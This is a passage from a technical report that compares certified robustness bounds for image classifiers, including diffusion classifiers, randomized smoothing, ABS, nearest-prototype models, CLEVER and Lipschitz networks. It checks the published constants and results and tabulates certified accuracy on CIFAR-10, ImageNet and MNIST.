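The derivation of the ELBO fixes the weights at (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³, which strongly favours faint noise. Per unit of noise level, an error at level 0.01 counts a million times as much as one at level 1. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen and colleagues found that a classifier with these weights had 44.5% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85.8% for equal weights and 94.9% for the weights from the model's own training. The ELBO weights probably do worse because all ten denoisers recover the image almost equally well at faint noise, so their errors carry little information about the class. In practice,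 the scores are therefore reweighted ELBOs, which are no longer lower bounds on the log-likelihood. The robustness bounds below hold for any fixed weights.

### Why noise limits the slope

Take any quantity between 0 and 1 that a network computes from a noisy copy of the image, however erratically, and average it over all possible noisy copies. The copies form a Gaussian cloud around the image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap except for a share of

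2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 ≤ r/(√(2π) σ) ≈ 0.40 r/σ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average can change only through the part that does not overlap. With a noise level of 0.5, moving the image by 0.1 therefore changes the average by at most 0.08, whatever the network's weights are.

The squared error per pixel value is a quantity of this kind, provided the program clips the network's output to the range from 0 to 1. The error also depends on the image directly, because the clean image is the target, and this adds a second term to the slope. Chen and colleagues turn the scores into class probabilities P_y with a softmax. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

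|P_y(x + δ) − P_y(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖, with L = (1/(2√2)) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · (1/T) Σ_t w_t/σ_t

Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the chosen class and p_B an upper bound on the probability of every other class. The decision then cannot flip within

R = (p_A − p_B)/(2L) = √2 T (p_A − p_B) / [ (√(2/π) + 2/√D) Σ_t w_t/σ_t ]

The factor of 2 in front of L is needed because a perturbation can lower the classifier's output for the chosen class while raising its output for a rival. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a general form of this rule for classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant.

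### Checking the constants

Three constants in L differ from what the derivation gives. As with the ABS formulas, the corrections are this report's own.

The constant √(2/π), about 0.80, is twice the 0.40 from the overlap argument, which Chen and colleagues also derive in their appendix. This part of L is therefore larger than necessary, but the bound remains valid.

The other two errors can make L too small. The term 2/√D comes from the image's role as the target x in ‖h − x‖². Differentiating with respect to this x alone gives −2(h − x), with no division by the noise level, so level t should contribute 2w_t/√D, not 2w_t/(√D σ_t). The published term is too small at noise levels above 1 and larger than necessary at levels below 1. The softmax factor makes L too small at every noise level because it should be 1/2, not 1/(2√2). For example, if two classes have scores Mx and −Mx for a one-dimensional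 input x, the probability of either class changes at a rate of M/2 at x = 0, which exceeds the theorem's bound of M/(2√2).

The published radii probably survive, because Chen and colleagues computed them from the gap between scores and not from the probabilities. The corrected slope of a single score is

M = (1/T) Σ_t w_t (0.40/σ_t + 2/√D)

and the radius is the score gap divided by 2M. On CIFAR-10, the slope they used is at least this large whenever a twelfth or more of the total weight lies at noise levels of 1 or below.

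### A very small radius

For the original diffusion classifier, the radius is at most about 0.39, the value given by p_A = 1 and p_B = 0. Chen and colleagues obtained an average radius of 0.0002. Equal weights raised the average to 0.009, and it reached 0.156 only when they shifted weight towards heavier noise, for example by dropping every noise level up to 0.5.

The 0.39 and the 0.156 therefore belong to differently weighted classifiers, which changes the comparison at the end of the previous section. The attacks there implied a mean distance of at least 0.38 for the plain classifier, whose certified average is 0.0002. These two bounds differ by a factor of about 1,900, compared with around three for ABS. Chen and colleagues warn that the reweighted classifier is not necessarily more robust than the original. Heavier noise makes a large radius easier to prove but makes the images harder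 to tell apart.

An example with made-up errors shows where the looseness comes from. Suppose a classifier uses a single noise level of 1 with a weight of 1, and the mean squared error per pixel value is 0.020 under the image's own class and 0.022 under the nearest rival, so the score gap is 0.002. Each score can change by at most 0.40 + 0.036, or about 0.435, per unit of distance. The gap can therefore shrink by at most 0.87 per unit, which gives a radius of 0.002/0.87 = 0.0023.

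The slope of 0.40 would occur only if the error were 0 for every noisy copy on one side of a plane through the image and 1 for every copy on the other. A real denoiser's error stays near 0.02, and the errors of two classes tend to rise and fall together because some images are harder to denoise than others. The bound uses neither fact and applies the worst slope along the whole path of the perturbation. A proof that the error never exceeds 0.05 would cut the 0.40 to 0.02. But the proof would require verifying a denoiser with 55 million parameters, and verification is already difficult at a few million.

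### How the scale of the scores enters

Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change any label, so it should not change the radius either. Chen and colleagues argue that the radius stays the same because the gap and the slope grow by the same factor. This is true of the scores but not of the probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

In the example above with ten classes, where all nine rivals have an error of 0.022, the scores as defined give almost equal probabilities. The top one leads by only 0.0002, and the corrected theorem gives a radius of 0.00046. Undoing the division by D multiplies the scores by 3,072 and increases the lead to 0.98, but the slope also grows 3,072-fold, and the radius is 0.00073. The score gap gives a radius of 0.0023 in both cases, so a bound should start from the scores.

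The same point applies to the ceiling of 0.39, which depends on the scale chosen for the softmax. Scaling the scores down would raise the ceiling without making any image safer. The point also applies to an experiment in which Chen and colleagues searched for the steepest slope of the class probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set and found none above 0.02. With a lead of 0.0002, even a slope this small would allow a radius of only 0.005. The slope is also only an estimate, because a search can miss the maximum, as CLEVER's can.

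### Smoothing the classifier instead

Randomized smoothing also uses noise to limit the slope, but it applies the limit to votes. A program makes many noisy copies of the input, a base classifier labels each one, and the most common label wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has a vote share of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, the winner cannot change within an L2 distance of

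R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof finds the base classifier for which moving the image most reduces the winning class's share of the noisy copies. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement and assigns the losing class to every copy beyond it, on the side towards which the image moves. A move of length r reduces the winner's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which equals one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

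The bound is therefore exact for a linear classifier. In the two-Gaussian example, the boundary was flat and 1.2 away from the input. With σ = 1, the share of noisy copies on the correct side is Φ(1.2) = 88.5%, and applying the formula to this share gives 1.2.

This bound is again a gap divided by a slope. The transformed share Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the gap between two transformed shares can shrink by at most 2/σ. A constant slope on the untransformed shares, as in the overlap argument, would give a bound of only 0.50 for vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and at most 0.63 for any shares at this noise level. The transformation removes this limit because a share close to 1 can fall only slowly at first.

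The theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier, which may itself be random. The noise inside a diffusion classifier is therefore no obstacle.

### Scoring an image that is already noisy

The base classifier has to be accurate on noisy images, or its votes will be spread across classes. On CIFAR-10, noise of level 0.5 has a typical length of 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 certified above with that noise. The plain diffusion classifier is designed for clean images. On a noisy image, its scores measure how well each denoiser reproduces both the picture and the noise.

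Chen and colleagues therefore derive an ELBO for the noisy image itself. Call the noisy copy v and its noise level s. Only noise levels above s now count. For each of them, the program adds more noise to v to get an image x_{t+1} at level σ_{t+1}, and then compares two predictions of the slightly less noisy image at level σ_t. One prediction uses v, which is known:

[ (σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) v + (σ_t² − s²) x_{t+1} ] / (σ_{t+1}² − s²)

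The other uses the denoiser for class y:

[ (σ_{t+1}² − σ_t²) h_{t+1}(x_{t+1}, y) + σ_t² x_{t+1} ] / σ_{t+1}²

The class score is the negative weighted sum of the squared differences between them. Chen and colleagues call this version the Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC). When s = 0, it compares the clean image with the denoiser's output, as before.

Its weights cause the same problem as those of the original ELBO. At a noise level of 0.25, the derived weights gave an accuracy of 67.5%, and ignoring all levels up to 1 raised it to 82.8%. Chen and colleagues tried to learn the best weights, but the errors varied too much between samples.

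Their other version, the Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier or APNDC, is simpler. It first denoises v once, without a class label, to get an estimate of the clean image. It then scores each class by how closely its denoiser arrives at the same estimate from noisier versions of v:

−Σ_t w_t ‖h_s(v) − h_{t+1}(x_{t+1}, y)‖²

Here h_s(v) is the estimate, and computing it takes only one more pass through the network. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as an average of EPNDC scores over many images similar to v, which would explain why it works better. With 100 noise levels, APNDC certified 50.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 35.7% for EPNDC. A shortcut that denoises the image and then runs the plain diffusion classifier certified 41.2%.

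(The paper's pseudocode for both versions omits the minus sign. Anyone who copies it literally will get a classifier that picks the class with the largest error.)

### The ceiling set by sampling

No program can compute the vote shares exactly, so the procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates them. It picks the candidate class from a small first sample, usually 100 copies. It then uses a fresh, larger sample to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's share, and sets p_B to 1 − p_A. If the classifier assigns 9,000 of 10,000 copies to the candidate class, the share is at least 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.61.

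Even unanimous votes do not prove that the share is 1. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound at error probability α is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed

σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, the share is at least 0.99931 and the ceiling is about 3.2σ. The ceiling is 2.5σ for 1,000 votes and 3.8σ for 100,000.

The ceiling is visible in the results that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports for a smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 votes per image. At noise level 0.25, where the ceiling is 0.80, the classifier certified 35.3% of images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. At noise level 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.6, it certified 11.2% at a radius of 1.5 and none at 1.75. More noise raises the ceiling but lowers accuracy. The same classifier labelled 86.6% of images correctly at noise level 0.25 and 48.0% at level 1.

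Near the maximum certifiable radius, very few votes can go to other classes. At noise level 0.25, a radius of 0.75 requires a share of 0.99865 for the winning class. With 10,000 votes, at most three may go to other classes. With 100,000 votes, about a hundred may, a rate about three times as high.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a proved radius at least that large. Chen and colleagues measured it on 512 images from CIFAR-10 and 512 from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank the ImageNet images to 64 by 64 pixels, and used 10,000 votes per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. DensePure, the strongest earlier method in their CIFAR-10 comparison, cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

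| | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APNDC | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet 64×64, APNDC | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet 64×64, DensePure | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |

For each radius, the table gives the best result over noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and no single classifier achieves all the results in a row. On CIFAR-10, the APNDC classifier that gives the first three figures labels 91.2% of clean images correctly. The one that gives the 38.2% figure labels only 77.3% correctly, because the lowest noise level cannot reach a radius of 1.0. On ImageNet, the selected classifier's clean accuracy drops from 54.4% for a radius of 0.5 to 43.5% for a radius of 0.75.

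Sampling error is again about four points either way, and the lead of 0.8 points at a radius of 1.0 is a difference of four images. However, APNDC used a tenth as many votes per image as the earlier methods on CIFAR-10, and DensePure's CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on extra data.

Chen and colleagues also used the same CIFAR-10 diffusion model only to clean the noisy copies, then classified the cleaned copies with an ordinary network and took a vote. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 59.8%, 11 points lower than with APNDC. Because both methods use the same diffusion model, APNDC's advantage comes from scoring by likelihood.

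### The cost

Each vote requires a score for every class, and each score requires a pass through the network at every noise level. Chen and colleagues put the total for one CIFAR-10 image at 10⁸ network evaluations with 100 noise levels and 10⁹ with 1,000, which is the setting used for the figures in the table. Both totals are ten times what their settings imply, since 10,000 votes, 10 classes and 100 noise levels give 10⁷ evaluations. The totals would be right for 100,000 votes, the number used in earlier work.

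Two methods reduce the computation required. One gives every class the same noisy images. Some noisy images are hard to denoise under any label, and if each class draws its own, that difference can outweigh the difference between classes. With shared noise it largely cancels. The plain diffusion classifier then kept its accuracy with as few as eight noise levels. For APNDC, using 100 levels instead of 1,000 lowered certified accuracy by about three points.

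The other method, sift-and-refine, is for datasets with many classes. The program first compares all classes at a few noise levels and drops any whose error exceeds the smallest by more than a set threshold. It then uses the remaining evaluations on the classes that are left. Certifying one ImageNet image on one graphics processor would take about 3 million seconds (35 days) without sift-and-refine, and takes about 100,000 seconds (28 hours) with it. This is a 30-fold reduction, whereas the paper's introduction mentions a factor of 1,000. At 28 hours per image, 512 images take more than a year and a half of processor time.

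Neither shortcut can invalidate a certificate. If sift-and-refine drops the right class too early, the vote goes to another class and the certified radius shrinks. Shared noise is also safe as long as each of the 10,000 copies gets its own fresh noise, because the confidence bound assumes independent votes. Reusing one set of internal noise for all the copies would certify a different classifier, one in which that noise is fixed, and the same noise would then have to be used whenever the classifier is run.

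### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed vote. It gives no radius for the plain diffusion classifier, which labels the image directly, or for a single run of APNDC on one noisy copy. Chen and colleagues still recommend the plain classifier for practical use. They expect it to be more robust than the other two, even the one with the best certificate, because it uses the image at every noise level, including almost clean versions.

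The error probability of 0.001 is the chance, for each image, that sampling produces a radius that is too large. Across 512 images, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 40%, but the expected number is about 0.5, too few to change the percentages much.

The theorem also describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A deployed classifier uses finitely many and abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can move the image to just inside the certified radius, where the winner's share is barely above one half. The classifier then abstains most of the time, even though the ideal vote would still have the same winner. On unaltered ImageNet images, their classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000.

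Setting p_B to 1 − p_A makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, especially with many classes. If the top class has 40% of the votes and no other class has more than 5%, this simple rule gives no certified radius, while the full formula gives a radius of 0.35 at a noise level of 0.5. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) develops tighter confidence intervals for several classes at once. On ImageNet, these intervals are typically as tight as if there were only three to five classes.

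The guarantee is for the L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Covering the 8/255 usually allowed in attacks would require a radius of 1.74.

As with other bounds on class scores, the certificate remains valid when the ELBO is loose or when APNDC's approximation is used. But if poor scores split the votes among classes, the certified radius shrinks. If they consistently favour the wrong class, the certificate only guarantees that the classifier will keep making the same wrong prediction within the radius.

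### Newer certificates

No new certificate for a diffusion classifier or any other deep generative classifier seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Most recent work on smoothing uses the diffusion model only to clean the noisy copies, and an ordinary network then classifies them for the vote. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced this combination with off-the-shelf models and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

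That is far above APNDC's 38.3% at the same radius, but the tasks differ, since Carlini and colleagues worked at full resolution with a standard high-accuracy classifier. Cohen and colleagues explain that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise per pixel before its content disappears, which allows larger radii to be certified. The setting made a large difference for DensePure, which certified 29.3% at 64 by 64 pixels in the tests of Chen and colleagues, and 64.6% at full resolution with a stronger classifier in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025).

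These are some of the newer full-resolution results on ImageNet:

| Method | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained to be consistent across noise levels (2025) | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Denoiser plus adversarially fine-tuned classifier (2025) | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The network in the top row, from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, uses no separate denoiser and certifies an image in 1 minute 41 seconds. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) obtained the results below it in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by fine-tuning the ordinary classifier on the noise patterns that the denoiser handles worst. The 74% was measured on only 100 test images, so it could be off by nearly nine points.

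On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 69.6%, 62.8%, 54.6% and 46.6% at radii of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. APNDC is ahead at the two smaller radii, level at 0.75 and 8 points behind at 1.0. However, they used a fairly small voting network, so cleaning and voting can do better than this. Baselines also differ between the two papers. SmoothAdv, an earlier smoothing method, has 68.0% at a radius of 0.25 in one and 74.9% in the other.

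*Dual Randomized Smoothing* addresses the trade-off between noise and accuracy by using a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, because the guarantee fails if the perturbation can change the noise level. The method puts no restriction on the voting classifier, so it should also work with APNDC, though this would require even more computation.

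Lipschitz networks don't need sampling. Their layers are designed to have a controlled slope, so the gap-over-slope rule applies directly and gives a certificate without an error probability. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates that require a single pass through the network, compared with at least ten million passes for APNDC on CIFAR-10. Lipschitz networks long performed poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled one to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

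## Comparing the estimate with other measures of robustness

The results so far are means, medians and accuracies at a fixed perturbation size, which all describe the same curve. For each size r, the curve gives the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to size r. It starts at the clean accuracy and falls as r grows. Robust accuracy is the curve's height at a chosen r, the median perturbation is the r at which it reaches 50%, and the mean perturbation is the area under it.

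### Where the threshold decides the ranking

When two such curves cross, the summaries can rank the classifiers differently. In the L-infinity tests by Schott and colleagues, the network of Madry and colleagues had higher accuracy than Binary ABS at a perturbation size of 0.3 (88% against 77%) but a smaller median perturbation (0.34 against 0.44). The network's accuracy fell 38 points between 0.3 and 0.34, while that of Binary ABS fell 27 points between 0.3 and 0.44.

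One would expect this steep drop from training that rewards robustness only up to 0.3. If an attacker is known to be able to change pixels by at most 0.3, the network is still the better choice. Without such a limit, 0.3 is an arbitrary point on the curve at which to compare the two models, and it favors the network.

Schott and colleagues count a failed attack as an infinite distance, so a single failure makes the mean distance infinite, while the median stays finite unless at least half the attacks fail. Lower bounds are always finite, so they can be averaged, but the average doesn't show how many of them are zero.

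An attack can miss a small perturbation, so a curve drawn from attacks lies on or above the true one. A curve drawn from valid lower bounds lies on or below it. We can be sure that one classifier is more robust than another at a given perturbation size only if the first classifier's lower-bound curve is above the second's attack curve at that size. The comparison between 88% and 77% uses two attack curves, so a better attack on either model could change it.

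### A proved bound for a small network

Schott and colleagues compared their lower bound of 0.690 for ABS with a guarantee from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017). That guarantee applies the gap-over-slope rule with a proved limit on the slope anywhere within a radius R of the image. A binary search finds the R that gives the largest safe distance.

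Replacing the bound on the slope near the image with a single bound for the whole input space shrank the average guarantee to between 13% and 69% of its size, depending on the dataset and the training method.

The slope bound could be computed only for networks with one hidden layer. The input to a hidden unit can change by at most R times the length of the unit's weight vector, which limits how steep the unit can become. A formula combines these limits over all 1,024 units. With more layers, the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificates of Lipschitz networks can be derived from the same result.

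According to Schott and colleagues, the method gives a mean L2 guarantee of 0.48 on MNIST for an adversarially trained network with 99% accuracy. (Hein and Andriushchenko plot their guarantees instead of listing them. Their table does contain the numbers 0.69 and 0.48, but these are ratios between global and local guarantees, not distances.)

The values 0.690 and 0.48 don't show that ABS is more robust. The 0.48 is proved, apart from rounding, whereas the 0.690 depends on a search for the nearest rival reconstruction. If the search overestimates the distance to that reconstruction, the ABS bound rises by at least half the error, so an average error of 0.42 or less would erase the lead of 0.21. Even two proved lower bounds wouldn't establish which of two classifiers is more robust, because either true distance could be far above its bound, as with prototype classifiers.

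### Prototype classifiers

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a set of example images for each class and gives an input the label of the closest one. Unlike a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, it can learn these prototypes in training. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, prove that no perturbation shorter than

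(d − a)/2

can change the label, where a is the distance to the nearest prototype of the chosen class and d the distance to the nearest prototype of any other. This is the ABS bound without its prior term. It holds in any norm, as long as the classifier measures distance in the same norm.

Unlike in ABS, a and d come from a finite list, so the program can find them exactly. After the classifier has run, computing the certificate takes one subtraction and one halving.

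One of their models comes even closer to ABS. In it, each prototype is a flat surface instead of a single image. The surface contains every image t + Bθ, where t is a fixed image, the columns of B are perpendicular directions of unit length, and θ is a vector of coefficients. This is a decoder too, but a linear one, with θ as the latent vector. The nearest image on the surface has a formula:

t + BBᵀ(x − t)

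The method involves no search that could miss the optimum. With ten 12-dimensional surfaces per digit, the model labelled 97.1% of clean MNIST digits correctly and certified 44.7% at an L2 distance of 1.58. ABS reaches 99.0% on clean digits, probably in part because its curved surfaces fit handwriting better.

### ABS as a prototype classifier

The connection also gives a second bound for ABS, which follows from the formulas above but does not appear in the ABS paper. ABS picks the class with the smallest value of

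σ²‖z‖² + ‖G_k(z) − x‖²

This is a squared distance in a space with eight extra coordinates. One point is the image followed by eight zeros, and the other is the decoder's output followed by σz. In this larger space ABS is a nearest-prototype classifier with infinitely many prototypes. Let s_c be the distance to the nearest prototype of the image's own class and s_j the distance to the nearest rival. Moving the image by ε changes each of them by at most ε, so

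(s_j − s_c)/2

is a lower bound on the perturbation.

In the running example, s_c = √(4 + 4) = 2.83. If the rival's best latent vector produces an image at distance 4 and has ‖w‖² = 8, then s_j = √(16 + 4) = 4.47 and the new bound is 0.82, compared with 0.667 from the original formula. If the rival has no prior penalty, s_j is 4 and the new bound is 0.59. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

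The new bound uses only latent vectors that ABS has already found when it labels the image, so it needs no separate search for d. It is positive for every correctly labelled image unless another class ties with the correct one. For example, when d = 2.5 and ‖w‖² = 8, the new bound is 0.19, while the original formula gives zero. But the new bound depends on finding the best latent vector for each rival class, and it is too large if the search misses one.

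### How loose is half the gap?

Saralajew and colleagues call their bound tight, meaning it is exact for some inputs, but it can be very loose for typical inputs. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) computes the exact minimal perturbation for classifiers of this kind that use L2 distance.

The boundary between one prototype of the image's own class and one rival prototype is flat and lies (d² − a²)/(2D) from the image, as for two Gaussian classes. Here a and d are the image's distances from the own-class prototype and the rival, and D is the distance between the two prototypes. To flip the label, an attacker has to move the image closer to some rival prototype than to every prototype of its own class. For a given rival, each own-class prototype therefore gives a lower bound on the perturbation needed, and the largest of these bounds is the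 best. The smallest of these best bounds over all rivals is a lower bound on the perturbation that flips the label.

The exact answer comes from finding the nearest legal image that satisfies all the conditions for a given rival at once. This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem for which standard software finds the true minimum. The search took about half a second per MNIST image with 4,000 prototypes.

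These are the mean L2 distances for that classifier:

| Method | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Half the gap | 0.39 |
| Flat boundary between pairs of prototypes | 1.86 |
| The same, with pixels kept between 0 and 1 | 1.96 |
| Exact minimum | 1.99 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Someone who saw only the first row would rank the classifier below Hein and Andriushchenko's network, although its true mean distance is four times that network's guarantee.

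The factor of five between the first row and the last is probably larger than usual, because Voráček and Hein trained the classifier to maximise the pairwise bound. But the half-gap formula was also loose for a model from Saralajew and colleagues. At an L2 distance of 1.58, it certified 34.4% of digits, while the exact calculation certified 67.1%.

For ABS, the smallest perturbations that attacks found were roughly three times the lower bound. The prototype results show that a formula of this type can produce a gap of that size without any weakness in the attacks. They also suggest that the first improvement to the ABS estimate should be a ratio that uses the same perturbation for both classes. This is the ABS version of the second row, where that change alone closed most of the gap for the prototypes.

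The half-gap formula does much better when the classifier measures distance in the L-infinity norm. In that setting, Voráček and Hein's mean bounds were 0.355 for half the gap and 0.362 for their best formula. This is probably because an L-infinity distance depends only on the pixel that differs most. An attacker can often use one pixel to move away from the prototype of the input's own class and other pixels to approach the rival prototype, so the worst case that the formula assumes is nearly achievable.

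### Does ABS beat an exact result?

We can also check the attacks against exact distances. Schott and colleagues attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST and measured an accuracy of 53% at an L2 distance of 1.5. Voráček and Hein calculated an exact accuracy of 52.1% for their nearest-neighbour classifier at the same distance. Both classifiers label 96.9% of clean digits correctly, so they are probably the same. If so, the attacks came within one percentage point of the true value, which is some evidence that they were also reasonably strong on ABS. The evidence is limited because ABS compares an image with reconstructions that move as the image changes, while the stored images in a nearest-neighbour classifier stay fixed.

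At the same distance of 1.5, attacks left ABS with 80% accuracy, and the prototype classifier of Voráček and Hein has an exact robust accuracy of 75.5%. ABS may be slightly more robust, but these figures don't prove it, because the 80% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. The published lower bounds don't prove it either. Their mean is 0.690, so at most 46% of the images can have a bound of 1.5 or more.

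Voráček and Hein list a network trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that optimises proved bounds during training. At an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.3, this network is more robust than Binary ABS and the network of Madry and colleagues. Its certified accuracy of 93.0% is a lower limit on its accuracy under any attack, whereas attacks had already reduced the accuracy of Binary ABS to 77% and that of the Madry network to 88%, which are upper limits. The ranking by median adversarial perturbation is less clear. The CROWN-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 87.4% at 0.4, so its median is above 0.4, while the median for Binary ABS is at most 0.44.

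### Certified accuracy on MNIST in 2026

For small networks, the lower bounds on robustness from proofs are now close to the upper bounds from attacks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compared its own certification method with α,β-CROWN, an established verification program, and with a PGD attack. The comparison used four MNIST networks, an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.2, and the same 300 images for each method.

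| Training method | Clean | α,β-CROWN | New method | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 99.0% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.7% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepPoly | 98.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 90.3% |
| Dual-WK | 82.0% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

On these images, the true robust accuracy of the CROWN-IBP network is between 88.3% and 90.0%. Nobody has published an interval nearly as narrow for ABS. Reporting both ends of the interval is good practice. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does this by reporting certified accuracy as the lower end and accuracy under AutoAttack as the upper end.

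Certified accuracy depends on both how robust the network is and how well the proof method suits it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) applied a certification method based on linear programming to two MNIST networks, using an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.1. Certified accuracy was 88% for the network trained with the same kind of bound and 42% for the one trained with a different kind, though the second network may be just as robust. A tighter method based on semidefinite programming can certify some of the images that the linear method misses, but it took an average of 35 minutes per rival class, or more than five hours to check all nine rival classes for one image.

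Certified robustness can also vary with the random seed used in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differ only in this seed. On MNIST, the standard deviation between seeds was larger than 9.85 percentage points, the largest gain reported in the 11 papers on improving certified robustness that the study surveyed. The ± 0.005 attached to the ABS bound reflects only different seeds in the latent search, so it doesn't indicate how much the bound would change if someone trained ABS again.

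### CLEVER

CLEVER also estimates a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, but for ordinary networks. To compare an image's class with one rival class, Weng and colleagues draw 1,024 random points within a radius R of the image and record the steepest slope of the gap between the two class scores. They repeat this 500 times and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which extreme value theory uses to model the maximum of many random draws, to the 500 maxima. The fitted distribution's upper end point is their estimate of the steepest slope. The CLEVER score is the gap at the image divided by this slope, or R if R is smaller.

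A statistical test accepted the fitted distribution for nearly every image. But the test uses only the sampled slopes, so it can't detect a steep region that the samples missed.

Weng and colleagues' own results show that CLEVER scores can be too high. They attacked images towards the least likely class on an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, whose outputs stop rising at a fixed maximum. The successful perturbations had a mean L2 size of 2.35, but the mean CLEVER score was 3.31. The attack succeeded on every image, so the mean of a valid lower bound could not exceed 2.35. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the score exceeded the size of the perturbation found by the attack for up to 25% of images, although Weng and colleagues describe these differences as fairly small.

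The error can be much worse, as in the rounding example from Goodfellow, where the score takes its maximum value R whatever the true distance is. He points out that this can happen by accident, because a sigmoid unit with a large input has a slope so close to zero that a computer rounds it to zero. The program gives no warning, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

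*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addresses masked gradients. The extension runs the rounding step as usual but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the slope. This handles a rounding step that the user knows about, but not accidental flat regions elsewhere in the network.

### A missed slope and a missed reconstruction

CLEVER and the ABS bound can both overestimate robustness. CLEVER does so when its search for the steepest slope returns one below the true maximum, and the ABS bound does so when its search for the nearest reconstruction from a rival class returns one that is too far away. Repeated runs may not reveal either error.

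CLEVER's search is harder than that of ABS, however. ABS searches eight latent dimensions and improves its best starting point by gradient descent. CLEVER samples all 784 pixel dimensions of an MNIST image and does not refine the samples. Nearly all the volume of a ball in so many dimensions lies close to its surface. When CLEVER samples uniformly from an L2 ball of radius R = 5, practically every point is more than 4.9 away from the image, and the chance that a given point lies within 2 of it is about 1 in 10^312. CLEVER therefore never measures slopes in the region where attacks on MNIST usually succeed.

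The errors also grow differently. If the search misses a rival reconstruction that is 0.2 closer, the ABS bound rises by slightly more than 0.1, whereas if the sampling misses a region twice as steep, the CLEVER score doubles, unless it has already reached R.

CLEVER works on any network whose gradients are available. Weng and colleagues suggest using it to spot weak attacks, because a score far below the smallest perturbation found by an attack may mean that a better attack exists. It would be a poor choice for ABS because it needs 512,000 slopes per rival class, each of which would require new latent searches, and the derivation of the ABS bound already supplies a valid slope.

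### Changing the model instead of the input

In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock keep the input fixed and measure how wrong the model's probabilities could be before the prediction changes. Their classifiers estimate a joint distribution over classes and discrete features. A neighbourhood of size δ around this distribution contains similar distributions, and the robustness of a prediction is the smallest δ at which one of them gives a different label.

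They use three kinds of neighbourhood. In the simplest, ε-contamination, each probability distribution q in the model can become (1 − δ)q + δq′, where q′ is any distribution. The second limits the total variation distance from q, and the third limits the chi-squared divergence from q.

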